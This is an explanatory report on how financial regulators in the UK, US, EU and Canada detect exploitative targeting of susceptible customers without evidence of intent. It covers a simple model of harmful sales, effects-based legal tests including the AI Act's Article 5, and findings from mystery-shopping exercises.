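# How financial conduct supervisors detect exploitative targeting without evidence of intent

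## What exploitative targeting is, and why intent is hard to observe

Exploitative targeting means steering harmful offers towards people because they are more likely to misjudge them, not because they need them more. In retail finance, the offer might be a loan, an insurance add-on or a credit card with a low introductory rate. People misjudge these products because of biases (many borrowers give too much weight to the present), lack of knowledge, or circumstances such as illness or a sudden shortage of cash. Susceptibility is how likely a person is to misjudge an offer for any of these reasons.

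Conduct supervisors are public bodies that check how financial firms treat their customers, including whether they target them exploitatively. A separate body often monitors whether firms are solvent. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct across the industry, while the Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examines banks and also lenders outside the banking system, such as payday lenders. These bodies can obtain prices, contracts and sales records, but they cannot directly observe what a firm's staff intended, and at some firms software now decides who gets which offer.

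### Supervision and enforcement

Most of a conduct supervisor's work is routine contact with firms. The CFPB (2026) tells newly supervised companies that its examiners collect information from other agencies and public sources, request documents, interview staff, test transactions and assess how the firm manages its own compliance. They then send the firm a report or letter, which may set out "matters requiring attention". The exchange is confidential because both sides need to speak frankly in what a federal appeals court, quoted by the CFPB, called a "relatively informal and more or less continuous" process of bank supervision.

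British practice puts more weight on how firms make their money. According to the FCA's *Our approach to supervision* (2024), supervisors group most firms by business model. At the firms that matter most to consumers or markets, they may also ask why some customers or products are profitable and whether the firm's incentives conflict with its customers' interests. Supervisors can ask these questions without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

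In enforcement, a regulator investigates a particular firm or person for an alleged breach and may impose a penalty. Few conduct problems get that far. In the year to March 2026, the FCA agreed 369 voluntary requirements, undertakings and directions with firms. Its enforcement staff issued 30 final notices, the documents that conclude a case, and the FCA fined seven firms. Over three-quarters of its enforcement work concerned financial crime, which leaves little for the treatment of customers. Under *ENFG 4 Publicity* (2025), a chapter of its enforcement guide, the FCA does not normally reveal that it is investigating a firm, though it ordinarily publishes final notices. It also puts most voluntary restrictions on a public register. Still, outsiders learn how supervisors detect exploitation mainly from a small and probably unrepresentative set of cases.

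Politics also affects how closely supervisors examine firms. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, the CFPB closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations after changing its priorities in 2025 and 2026. It has since opened one enforcement case, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically. *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026) reported that the agency picked roughly 70 firms for examination this year, about half the usual number. More than half of the spring examinations went through an "expedited review", a track for firms with at most minor lapses. Former officials found this odd because the CFPB is supposed to pick the riskiest companies. A clean examination result from such a year is weak evidence that a firm treated its customers well.

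An enforcement lawyer may have to prove purpose or knowledge, depending on the legal test, but a supervisor who wants a firm to change its sales page can often start with less evidence. The FCA accepts that some breaches come from mistakes "rather than deliberate intent", and it expects firms to prevent and repair those too.

### A small model of a harmful sale

Three quantities are enough to define exploitation. Let v be what a product is truly worth to a customer, b what the customer believes it is worth, and p the price. The customer buys if p is not above b, and loses by buying if v is below p. A sale therefore harms the customer when

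v < p ≤ b.

Exploitation is profit from sales that leave customers worse off while they believe they have gained. For example, if v = £80, b = £130 and p = £110, the customer pays £110 for something worth £80 and is £30 worse off, but believes the purchase brought a gain of £20.

In finance, v has to mean the value one could reasonably expect at the time of sale, because many products pay off only sometimes. A household that buys fairly priced fire insurance has not made a mistake if it never has a fire. Similarly, an investment that was terrible when it was sold remains so even if it happens to pay out.

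The gap between v and b comes from the law-and-economics literature. In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, Bar-Gill (2019) imagines two people who would get the same benefit from a health club and would each go at most once a month. One knows this, but the other expects to go every week and so will pay more for the same membership. A seller who charges each person the most they will pay will charge the second person for visits that never happen.

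Whether such a sale only transfers money or also wastes it depends on the seller's cost. Suppose the £110 product costs £60 to supply. The firm makes £50 and the customer loses £30, so together they are £20 better off. If it costs £90, the firm makes £20 and the customer still loses £30, so together they are £10 worse off. Bar-Gill shows that overestimation can cause this waste, because people buy things that cost more to make than they are worth.

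Supervisors can infer little about a firm from a single harmful sale, because any company that sells one product to many people at one price will sell it to somebody who overrates it. Some techniques exploit nearly everyone alike. Calo, in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), gives the example of a $9.99 price, which shoppers read as closer to nine dollars than to ten. Calo was more worried that firms could now find, and even trigger, a particular person's weaknesses.

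Targeting is that further step. A firm targets exploitatively when customers become more likely to receive a harmful offer as b − v rises, with need held constant. Need is v, what the product would really do for the customer. With v fixed, the gap can grow only if b grows, so the definition isolates the customer's error. An "offer" is a product on particular terms, so a worse price shown only to susceptible people counts. Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* studies nearly the same thing, which it defines as conditioning offers on outside information about consumers' naïveté. The customer's error has to drive who gets the offer, whether or not anyone intended it to.

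### Why need has to be held constant

Ordinary personalisation also treats people differently, and much of it helps them. Bar-Gill cites advertisements that match people with things they want, and loan pricing that reflects the borrower's creditworthiness and hence the lender's cost. But need and susceptibility often occur together. For example, people who are short of cash have more use for a loan and may also have less time to read its terms.

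Suppose a lender makes an offer to half of its high-need customers and a tenth of its low-need customers, and takes no account of susceptibility at all. With invented but plausible numbers, the result looks like this:

| | Susceptible customers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 30 offers to 60 people (50%) | 20 offers to 40 people (50%) |
| Low need | 2 offers to 20 people (10%) | 8 offers to 80 people (10%) |
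| All | 32 offers to 80 people (40%) | 28 offers to 120 people (23%) |

Overall, the lender seems to target susceptible people, but within each level of need it treats everyone the same. A comparison that ignores need can also hide real targeting if susceptible customers need the product less.

Three neighbouring practices are easy to confuse with exploitation. Deception creates the gap between b and v by a false or misleading statement, whereas a firm can exploit a gap that the customer brought along, with every word on the page true. Bad service lowers v. Bar-Gill mentions CableOne, an American cable company that boasted of giving worse service to customers with low credit scores. That is selective and unpleasant, but the company was selecting on how much money those customers brought in, and nothing in the story turns on their misjudging an offer. (If they had signed up expecting good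 service, it would.)

Price discrimination is the hardest of the three to separate. A firm might charge £125 to two customers who would each pay up to £130. If the product is actually worth £130 to the first and £80 to the second, the first gains £5 and the second loses £45. A firm that estimates only willingness to pay cannot tell them apart, and has no commercial reason to try. Bar-Gill cites the insurer Allstate, which was criticised for setting prices partly by how likely each person was to compare offers before buying. Some people don't compare because they are busy, others because they wrongly assume that all insurers charge much the same. Only the second group is mistaken about the market, but both are charged the higher price.

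Economists mostly judge these practices by their effect on total welfare, which includes firms' profits, and the results vary. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (2017) describes one class of markets in which perfect discrimination against naive customers maximises welfare, and another in which it has no effect on welfare. Total welfare cannot settle the matter for a conduct supervisor, which needs to know whether customers were left worse off.

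### Three situations inside the firm

When a supervisor finds that a firm's worst offers go mainly to people who misjudge them, the firm's staff may have intended that result. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers*, Bar-Gill describes phone companies and mortgage lenders that "deliberately design their products, contracts, and pricing structures" to take advantage of customers' cognitive limits. Staff at such a firm would have chosen a deferred fee, for example, because they expected customers to overlook it.

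Or staff may know that it happens and do nothing about it. For example, a product manager sees in the monthly figures that most of the profit on a credit card comes from people who had expected to clear their balance and did not. Nobody planned this or proposes to change it. The manager can use competition as an excuse. Calo, summarising the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, notes that firms that decline to use their customers' biases may lose the market to firms that use them.

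It is also possible that nobody knows the targeting is happening, because an optimiser is doing it. An optimiser is a system that tries variants and keeps those that score best on a set measure, called its objective function. The simplest case is an A/B test, in which the firm shows one version of a page to a random half of its visitors and another version to the rest, then keeps whichever sells more. A more elaborate optimiser makes many such comparisons at once and uses whatever data the firm holds to choose a version for each visitor.

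In the model, a customer buys when p is not above b, so the number of sales depends on b and p but not on v. A sale to someone with v = £130 adds the same to an optimiser's score as a sale to someone with v = £80. If some wording raises b without changing v, or if some visitors already overrate the product, an optimiser told only to sell more can end up favouring that wording and those visitors. Telling it to raise profit instead does not by itself fix this, because v affects the score only if the firm also counts something that depends on v, such as refunds or early cancellations. The same system may still serve other customers well. Bar-Gill and Sunstein, in *Algorithmic Harm*, expect algorithms to help people who are informed and unbiased and to harm those who are not.

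The boundaries between these situations are unclear. A manager who suspects what the optimiser has found but decides not to check is somewhere between tolerating the harm and being ignorant of it. A single internal report can move a whole firm from ignorance to tolerance.

Documents and testimony work best against people who meant to exploit customers. Colleagues have to share a plan to carry it out, so it tends to leave emails, slides, sales scripts and bonus schemes, as well as witnesses who can describe it. Careful staff write less down and use blander words, but there is usually something to find. Toleration leaves a thinner record, perhaps a report that reached a manager and got no reply. The report can show that the manager knew about the problem, but it is harder to show what the manager thought of it, because inaction leaves no record of the reasons for it.

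When an optimiser exploits customers without anyone at the firm noticing, the firm's records may contain no evidence of intent because there was none. The project brief may only set a goal of more sales, and the test log may only show that version B performed better. Staff who deny any plan to exploit customers are telling the truth, so further interviews won't reveal one. Reading the software may not help either. Bar-Gill told Harvard Magazine that with some machine-learning systems, sellers may not know how their own algorithm sets prices, and he was unsure whether anyone can make such systems transparent. A supervisor who relied on evidence of intent would catch firms whose staff put their plans in writing, but would miss an optimiser that did the same harm.

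### What leaves a trace

The conduct itself, however, looks much the same from outside whatever anyone intended, and it leaves three observable traces.

One is different treatment of customers with similar needs. This comes closest to the definition of targeting, and a supervisor can look for it without examining the algorithm. Bar-Gill suggested to Harvard Magazine that if less sophisticated consumers pay more than sophisticated ones, that outcome alone should trigger legal scrutiny. The firm will probably reply, sometimes correctly, that the customers differed in cost or need.

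Another trace is bad results for customers, such as losses, unexpected fees, insurance that pays out very little for each pound of premium, and buyers who cannot explain what they bought. These results help show whether p was above v, but not who received the offer or why. Any single bad result may be due to bad luck, so supervisors need results from many customers.

The third is profit concentrated in customers' mistakes. Imagine a credit card with 100 holders. Eighty use it as they expected to and bring in £5 of profit each, or £400 in all. The other twenty run up interest they had not foreseen and bring in £80 each, or £1,600. A fifth of the customers supply four-fifths of the profit, and most of that share would disappear if they had judged the card correctly. According to *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, such a lender has reason to lend more than is socially optimal, to increase the interest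 that naive borrowers unexpectedly pay. But real accounts record only who paid the interest, not whether they expected to. Some of those customers may have known quite well what the card would cost them, and to find out how many, a supervisor needs evidence of what they believed when they signed.

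## What the law requires a supervisor to prove

The legal test determines how much a supervisor has to find out about what customers believed or what staff intended. The result of a practice can satisfy an effects test, whatever the purpose of the practice. Most of the rules that protect financial customers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom work this way at least in part. A supervisor that doesn't have to prove intent must still prove the test's other elements, and some are hard to prove when the firm told customers the truth and each of them lost only a little.

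### Unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in the United States

The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss can count as substantial if enough people suffer it. The unfairness test does not require proof of intent.

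It is harder to prove that customers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. If a customer pays £110 for a product worth £80, and the price and terms were disclosed, the firm will reply that the customer could have read them and gone elsewhere. The agency then has to explain why ordinary people did not. Firms can also argue that a product's benefits outweigh the injury. With the credit card on which twenty of 100 holders supply most of the profit through interest they had not foreseen, the issuer could spend some of that money on a lower rate for everyone and count the other eighty holders' gain as such a benefit.

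A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers or is likely to, their understanding of it is reasonable, and the point is material, meaning likely to affect their choice. An honest mistake by the firm is no defence. But a firm that exploits a mistaken belief its customers already held may have said nothing false and left nothing out, and in that case the definition of deception fits its conduct poorly.

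Congress added the ban on abusive practices after the financial crisis, in which lenders had profited from mortgages that borrowers could not repay. The CFPB's *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2023) explains how the agency interprets "abusive". It cites Sheila Bair, who told Congress in 2007, when she headed a federal bank regulator, that unfairness could be "a restrictive legal standard".

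A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition. The CFPB wrote that an agency does not have to prove intent. It could show that the firm meant to impede understanding, that this was the natural consequence of the firm's actions, or that customers actually failed to understand as a result. In one complaint, the CFPB alleged that All American Check Cashing had its staff count out money on top of the receipt, which covered up the fee. That hides the fee whether or not a manager wanted it hidden. Moving a fee into a pop-up box because sales rose in an A/B test could also count as interference, even if no one meant to hide the fee.

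A practice is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the firm to act for them. This is the closest American law comes to prohibiting exploitative targeting. On the CFPB's reading, a customer's misunderstanding counts even if the firm did not cause it, it was unreasonable, and only some customers shared it. The agency does not have to prove substantial injury.

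To show that customers did not understand a product, the CFPB was prepared to use complaints, testimony, or an analysis of what reasonable people would likely understand. It also allowed an inference from the bargain itself, because people who buy a product with material costs and little or no benefit probably do not understand those costs. In the model's terms, a supervisor who can show that the price p was well above the true value v may infer that the believed value b was too high. The inference is weaker for a borrower who urgently needed cash and knowingly took a terrible loan, though that borrower may have been unable to protect their own interests.

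The CFPB suggested judging whether an advantage was unreasonable partly by asking whether the firm would have gained as much if customers had understood. The credit card firm plainly would not have, and the agency did not insist on an exact calculation. The agency added that firms often act unreasonably when they benefit from bad outcomes for customers or are indifferent to them. A manager who sees the monthly figures and does nothing fits that description fairly well.

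On the CFPB's own reasoning, an agency probably does not have to prove intent to take unreasonable advantage, but the CFPB did not say so. Weinberger, writing for Bloomberg, reported that consumer groups largely supported the CFPB's statement but wanted this point tightened. One of them, the Center for Responsible Lending, noted that the CFPB had dispensed with intent for material interference but had not been explicit about unreasonable advantage. The CFPB defined taking advantage as making use of something for one's own benefit, and a firm's software can make use of a customer's error without any of its staff noticing. An agency can also assess what the firm would have gained from customers who understood without proving anyone's state of mind. A firm could still argue that taking advantage of a weakness requires knowing about it.

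The CFPB withdrew the statement and 66 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the agency was still reviewing its guidance. The statute remains in force, and states can also enforce it. Their lawyers can still make all the same arguments, but they can no longer cite the statement as the agency's current position.

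### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative and exploitative AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to the point of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

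The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these provisions, though only the EU's Court of Justice can do so authoritatively. On the Commission's reading, intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. Paragraph 61 does require a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted decision, and from that decision to the harm, though the harm need not have happened yet. In the Commission's example, a well-being chatbot pushes some users into dangerous amounts of exercise. The ban can apply even if the provider wanted only to keep people healthy, as long as serious harm was reasonably likely and the provider had not taken suitable precautions.

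In retail finance, proving significant harm may be the bigger obstacle. The Commission counts financial harm and tells authorities to consider its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts. But it also expects the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. A bank whose system took €30 from each of a million customers might therefore escape the ban, even though they lost €30 million in total. EU consumer law has no such threshold and requires an authority to show only that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, so an authority dealing with many small losses may do better under that law.

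Article 5(1)(b) does not contain the word "purposefully". One of the Commission's examples is a system that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation, and so exploits their despair. Temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness can count as a specific situation, but loneliness cannot, because anyone may experience it. The provision covers people who overestimate how reliably they will clear a card balance only if the error comes from age, disability or a specific situation. The Commission also excludes targeting by characteristics such as phone model, city size and travel habits, where these do not correlate with a vulnerable group. An optimiser with enough of these variables might find the customers who misjudge an offer without singling out a group that the law protects.

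What a firm knew can also matter. Under paragraph 110, a system that inadvertently disadvantages poorer people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. But if the firm knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause serious harm, and does not correct it, the firm should be considered to be exploiting them. An authority may therefore still need evidence of what the firm knew, such as an internal report that reached a manager.

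In paragraph 69, the Commission states that Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may have learned to manipulate from its training data, or because human raters gave manipulative outputs higher scores. The Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely.

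This may not fit the word "purposefully", since in ordinary English a purpose belongs to somebody. The Commission wants authorities to interpret Article 5 narrowly because the fines are so high, and a defendant would surely cite this. The words "or the effect" do not settle the matter, since they describe the distortion of behaviour and not the technique. One could read the provision as aimed at a firm that deliberately uses a manipulative technique and then distorts people's decisions more than it meant to. On that reading, somebody must still have chosen the technique on purpose.

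The Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice, or "objectively" aims to. It points out that the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives which nobody programmed. This works reasonably well for an optimiser. If one learns to send loan offers late at night because tired people accept more of them, the timing serves the objective function, and it is not absurd to call it purposeful. The word would be odd for a chatbot that once alarmed a customer with a clumsy sentence, which is presumably the sort of case "merely incidental" describes.

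Many systems will fall between the two, and the Commission gives no test for classifying them. One possible test is to remove the manipulative feature and see whether the system's score falls. If it does, the manipulation contributed to the system's success, but usually only the firm can run this experiment. The Commission's reading is defensible for optimisers, but a court could reject it. An authority has a stronger case if the system gave customers false or misleading information, because the Commission lists deceptive techniques separately and defines them by their objective or effect.

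The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not address this problem. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, adds bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows points (a) and (b) unchanged. The new bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's *AI Act* overview now includes these bans but still refers firms to the 2025 guidelines.

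Under the new bans, a company may not put such a system on the market if generating the images is its intended purpose, or if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. With the second condition, lawmakers wrote into the statute roughly what the Commission has to infer from the word "purposefully" in paragraph 69. A defendant could argue that they would have done the same for manipulation if they had wanted to, though a later amendment on another subject is weak evidence of what an earlier text meant. Similar wording for manipulation would still not cover every lender, because a business that uses somebody else's system breaks the new bans only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

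### The United Kingdom's Consumer Duty

The FCA relies on the Consumer Duty, a general rule that applies to both people and software. Since July 2023, the Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its three cross-cutting rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price and value, communications, and customer support. Firms must also monitor the results.

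Good faith means honesty, fair and open dealing, and conduct consistent with what customers can reasonably expect. In its guidance on the rule, the FCA says a firm acts in bad faith if, for example, it seeks to exploit customers' emotions or behavioural biases to mislead them or create demand, or if it takes advantage of a customer's vulnerability in a way that is likely to cause detriment. "Seeks" suggests a purpose, so the first example fits a sales plan better than a tactic that an optimiser produced without anyone planning it.

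The rule on foreseeable harm is more useful against an optimiser. Under it, the FCA expects firms to ensure that no aspect of their business unfairly exploits customers' behavioural biases or characteristics of vulnerability. The standard is what a reasonable firm would have foreseen, so a manager cannot rely on ignorance of results they never checked.

The FCA's rules are broader than the AI Act because the FCA does not have to show that the victims belong to a listed group, that each of them suffered significant harm, or that the firm used a manipulative technique. It may still have to argue about what "unfairly" and "foreseeable" mean. Firms may pursue a profit, and they do not have to protect customers from a risk inherent in a product if they reasonably believe that those customers understood and accepted it. For example, an investor cannot complain merely because their shares fell.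 But a firm that tested only whether its sales page increased sales would struggle to explain why it believed its customers understood the risk.

Foreseeability is harder to show when the harm is new. The first lender whose optimiser finds an unfamiliar weakness in customers may have a fair defence, at least until bad results start to appear. Courts have had few chances to settle such questions, because customers cannot sue for damages for a breach of the Duty itself. For now, much depends on how the FCA applies its own wording.

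### Lending discrimination and the retreat from effects

American law on lending discrimination has moved in the opposite direction. Discrimination differs from exploitative targeting because it concerns race, sex, age and other protected characteristics, and it can harm people who fully understand an offer. But supervisors look for similar evidence of both by comparing how a lender treated groups of customers who were otherwise alike.

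The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the CFPB implements it through Regulation B. Regulation B used to include an effects test. Under that test, a lender could break the law with a neutral policy that harmed a protected group more than others, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB removed the test in a rule issued in April 2026 and effective 21 July. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a stand-in for race or sex.

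The CFPB relies on the Act's wording, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected characteristic and does not mention effects. The employment and housing statutes contain broader phrases, which the Supreme Court relied on when it recognised effects tests under those statutes. Critics reply that congressional committees endorsed an effects test for credit when Congress expanded the Act in 1976. Regulators recognised the test soon afterwards, and Congress did not remove it when it amended the Act again in 2010. The CFPB's textual argument is simpler, but its critics better explain what lawmakers expected. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they will decide this question for themselves.

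The rule already faces challenges in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over it on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. In *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, Law360 counts this as the second challenge.

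The effects test still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015. Some states also apply an effects test to other credit. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million over claims that, among other allegations, its automated underwriting had unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases at present. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, the general consumer protection agency, had also stopped enforcing effects-based discrimination claims.

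The gap is widest for car loans, credit cards and other borrowing unrelated to housing. If an optimiser learned to offer older borrowers worse terms without anyone at the lender intending it, Regulation B would no longer cover the result. The CFPB could still treat the practice as abusive if those borrowers had also misunderstood the terms and the lender profited from their misunderstanding.

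## Mystery shopping by supervisors

Under any of these laws, a supervisor needs to know what staff told customers and recommended to them. The firm's record of that conversation is usually written by the person who made the sale. In mystery shopping, the supervisor gets a separate account by sending trained people to pose as customers and record what staff say and offer.

CGAP, a financial-inclusion body housed at the World Bank, advises supervisors to decide first what they want to find out. They then choose the products, firms and sales channels, write customer profiles, train shoppers to play them, send the shoppers out, and compare the experiences of shoppers with different profiles. A market research firm usually does most of the fieldwork, partly because a supervisor's own staff may know too much to pass for ordinary customers.

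### The FSA's 2012 review

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA replaced in 2013, used mystery shopping to test investment advice at six large banks and building societies, and described the exercise in *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013). Between March and September 2012, the research firm GfK sent volunteers from its panel to ask for advice on investing £30,000 to £40,000 for growth. In nine out of ten visits they wanted to invest for at least five years, and in the rest for three to four years.

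Apart from that, the shoppers had no script. They answered the adviser's questions using their own finances and circumstances, which they were less likely to get wrong than invented details, and they did not know that the FSA had commissioned the work. Each shopper could make at most two visits, to different firms, so that no single shopper could skew the results. They went as far as they could without buying anything, and recorded every meeting.

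The FSA assessed 231 visits using the recordings and the documents that advisers had handed over. It scored suitability and disclosure separately. An adviser could fail on suitability by recommending something that did not fit the customer's finances, appetite for risk or timescale, or by gathering too little information to know whether it fitted. For disclosure, the FSA checked whether the adviser had supplied the required documents and spoken in a way that was clear, fair and not misleading.

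The FSA rated the advice unsuitable in 11 per cent of visits. In another 15 per cent, the adviser had gathered too little information for the FSA to tell whether the advice was good or bad. It treated both as breaches of its rules. Disclosure was unacceptable in 42 per cent of visits. Many of the suitability problems were rather mundane. One adviser asked a customer whether she worried about money more than her friends did. She said she hated questions like this and told the adviser to put "in between". The adviser accepted that without comment and then recommended a fund that was too risky for her.

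The 11 per cent rate of unsuitable advice depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Most of the shoppers who wanted their money back in three to four years received unsuitable advice. There were only about 23 of these visits, so they accounted for at least 12 of the 25 or so unsuitable recommendations overall, and the rate among the other shoppers can't have been much above 6 per cent. The FSA used the short-term scenario sparingly because a good adviser would probably suggest a savings account, which would leave no investment to assess. If it had split the visits evenly between this scenario and the others and found the same rates, it would have reported unsuitable advice in more than a quarter of them.

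The FSA was confident that its results were representative of each firm's wider sales. That claim is hard to accept in full, because the FSA decided how many shoppers wanted each timescale, and real customers may divide differently. CGAP is more cautious and treats mystery shopping as a way to find signs of trouble, not to measure how common it is.

### Checking the files against the recordings

After a meeting, the adviser normally writes a suitability report, which describes what the customer wants and explains the recommendation. The FSA could compare these reports with the recordings. One customer told her adviser that she wanted to invest for three years, then spend the money on an exotic holiday. The adviser recommended a medium to long-term product and wrote in the report that she wanted to invest for "at least five years", so the product would have looked suitable to anyone who read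 only the file.

Another adviser told a customer with no experience of the stock market that if they entered a term of five years, the firm's system would probably class the customer as cautious. The adviser said a longer term would allow a riskier investment and the customer could still take the money out after three years, then entered a term of 20 years.

The FSA found that advisers sometimes falsified a customer's term or income in this way because the system would not let them recommend something suitable. It saw no poor outcomes from the practice in the visits it assessed, but was concerned that the firms' controls might not catch the false entries. A customer who complained later would also have to dispute a file containing the false information.

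The files looked reassuring at Santander UK, one of the six firms. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014), the bank received few complaints about its investment sales, and its own checkers failed few of those sales. Until late 2011, the checkers mostly confirmed that advisers had followed the right steps, without judging whether the product suited the customer.

More careful reviewers did find problems in the same kind of paperwork. In 2011 the bank hired consultants to review 50 sales from one range of investments, and they judged only 58 per cent suitable. The FSA's mystery shopping later produced a similar figure, 63 per cent, across the bank's lump-sum advice. A good file review can therefore detect missing facts and contradictions without using shoppers. But if an adviser has recorded a complete and consistent set of false facts, the reviewer needs another account of the meeting.

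### Inferring motive

A recording rarely contains an admission of motive, so the FSA had to rule out other explanations. An adviser who asks few questions and recommends the wrong product may only be careless or badly trained. But some advisers gathered enough information to identify a suitable product and still recommended an unsuitable one. Some recommended an investment when the customer should have put the money in a deposit account, and some seemed to depart from their own firm's guidelines. The FSA concluded that "there may be other factors causing poor advice", and referred to its earlier finding that firms' bonus schemes could encourage mis-selling.

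This gives a supervisor a reason to look at pay and sales targets, but it is far from proof, because advisers can have all the facts and still misjudge them. To make a stronger case, the FSA would have had to show that advisers earned more from the unsuitable products than from suitable ones.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors in the EU, later looked at roughly that question. After sending mystery shoppers to ask about insurance policies that are also investments, it followed up on cases where sellers had not offered a suitable product. *Εγκύκλιος αριθμ. 25 292* (2026), a circular to Greek insurers, reports that in most of these cases the commission on the product offered was similar to the commission on the available alternatives, so commission did not appear to be the main reason for the unsuitable offers.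 EIOPA regarded this finding as only indicative. The comparison would also miss other incentives, such as a monthly sales target for one product.

On one of the FSA's visits, an adviser came close to exploitation in the sense used here. The adviser told a customer that he would "always get a return" and promised more than three times what the product could pay. The FSA thought the adviser appeared to be relying on the customer's inexperience to avoid being challenged. If so, the adviser used deception to raise b, the customer's belief about the product's value, and expected to succeed because this customer could not correct the error. But the FSA could not know whether the adviser would have said the same to an experienced investor. To find out, a supervisor needs testers who differ only in experience.

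### When shoppers do the judging

When supervisors cannot record the visits, they depend on what shoppers noticed and remembered. Between October and December 2019, the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) sent shoppers on 712 visits to branches of six large banks and had them fill in a questionnaire after each one. The shoppers asked about a chequing account, or about an account and a credit card. The FCAC's *Mystery shopping at domestic retail banks* reports that 15 per cent of shoppers judged the recommended account inappropriate for their needs, and 20 per cent judged the recommended card inappropriate.

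The agency asked for facts as well as these opinions. Of the cards that staff recommended, 28 per cent were premium cards, which require a personal income of at least $60,000 or a household income of at least $100,000. In 80 per cent of those cases staff had not asked about the shopper's income, and in 35 per cent the shopper earned too little to qualify.

Shoppers' general impressions were less reliable. Of those who thought the card recommendation was inappropriate, 45 per cent still rated the visit as positive. FCAC pointed out that a bank that monitors only customer satisfaction could miss a good deal of bad selling.

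In 2024 EIOPA's mystery shoppers made 568 visits in eight countries to test how insurance-based investment products (IBIPs) are sold, and 454 of the visits produced a detailed enough discussion to use. EIOPA reported in *Uncovering the IBIP Sales Process* (2025) that the shoppers often believed they had received detailed advice when they had not. The shoppers described the conversations, and national supervisors then judged the products. The supervisors found that 84 per cent of the products matched the shopper's profile on at least one of five features, which is a low bar. Only 44 per cent had a recommended holding period that fitted the 10 to 15 years the shopper had in mind, and about a quarter were too risky.

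EIOPA also found only a very weak correlation between how thoroughly sellers asked about a shopper's needs and how well the product met those needs. Shoppers' faulty memories could account for some of that. The finding is still a reason to read the FSA's second category with care, because an adviser who asks too few questions breaks the rules, but the customer may get a reasonable product anyway.

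FCAC went further than the FSA in comparing groups of shoppers. Those who identified as visible minorities or Indigenous people judged the recommended card inappropriate in 27 per cent of cases, against 18 per cent for the others. Staff also offered them overdraft protection (32 per cent against 18) and insurance on their card balance (13 per cent against 4) more often. Shoppers under 35 reported more unsuitable cards than those over 65. But the richest shoppers were more likely than any other income group to judge the card inappropriate (a third did), so the results do not look like a simple pattern of banks exploiting vulnerable customers.

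The exercise also does not show that the traits themselves caused these gaps, because the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, staff offered overdraft protection to 36 per cent of shoppers with an appointment and 17 per cent of those who walked in. If minority shoppers booked more often, that would explain part of the difference between them and other shoppers. FCAC limited its conclusions to the shoppers, products and banks in the exercise.

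### Products that nobody mentions

If staff never mention a product, the firm has no sale to review, and the customer may not know enough to complain. Mystery shoppers can detect the omission because the supervisor knows in advance which products staff should mention to them. The FCA has used mystery shoppers this way for basic bank accounts. These accounts have no overdraft and no fees for ordinary use, and the largest British providers must offer them to people who cannot get a standard account.

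In the FCA's *Retail banking* (2020), interviews alone would have given a much better impression of the banks than mystery shopping did. Most bank staff showed in interviews that they understood why these accounts mattered. But when shoppers then went to the same five banks with stories that should have made their eligibility clear, staff often told them nothing about the accounts.

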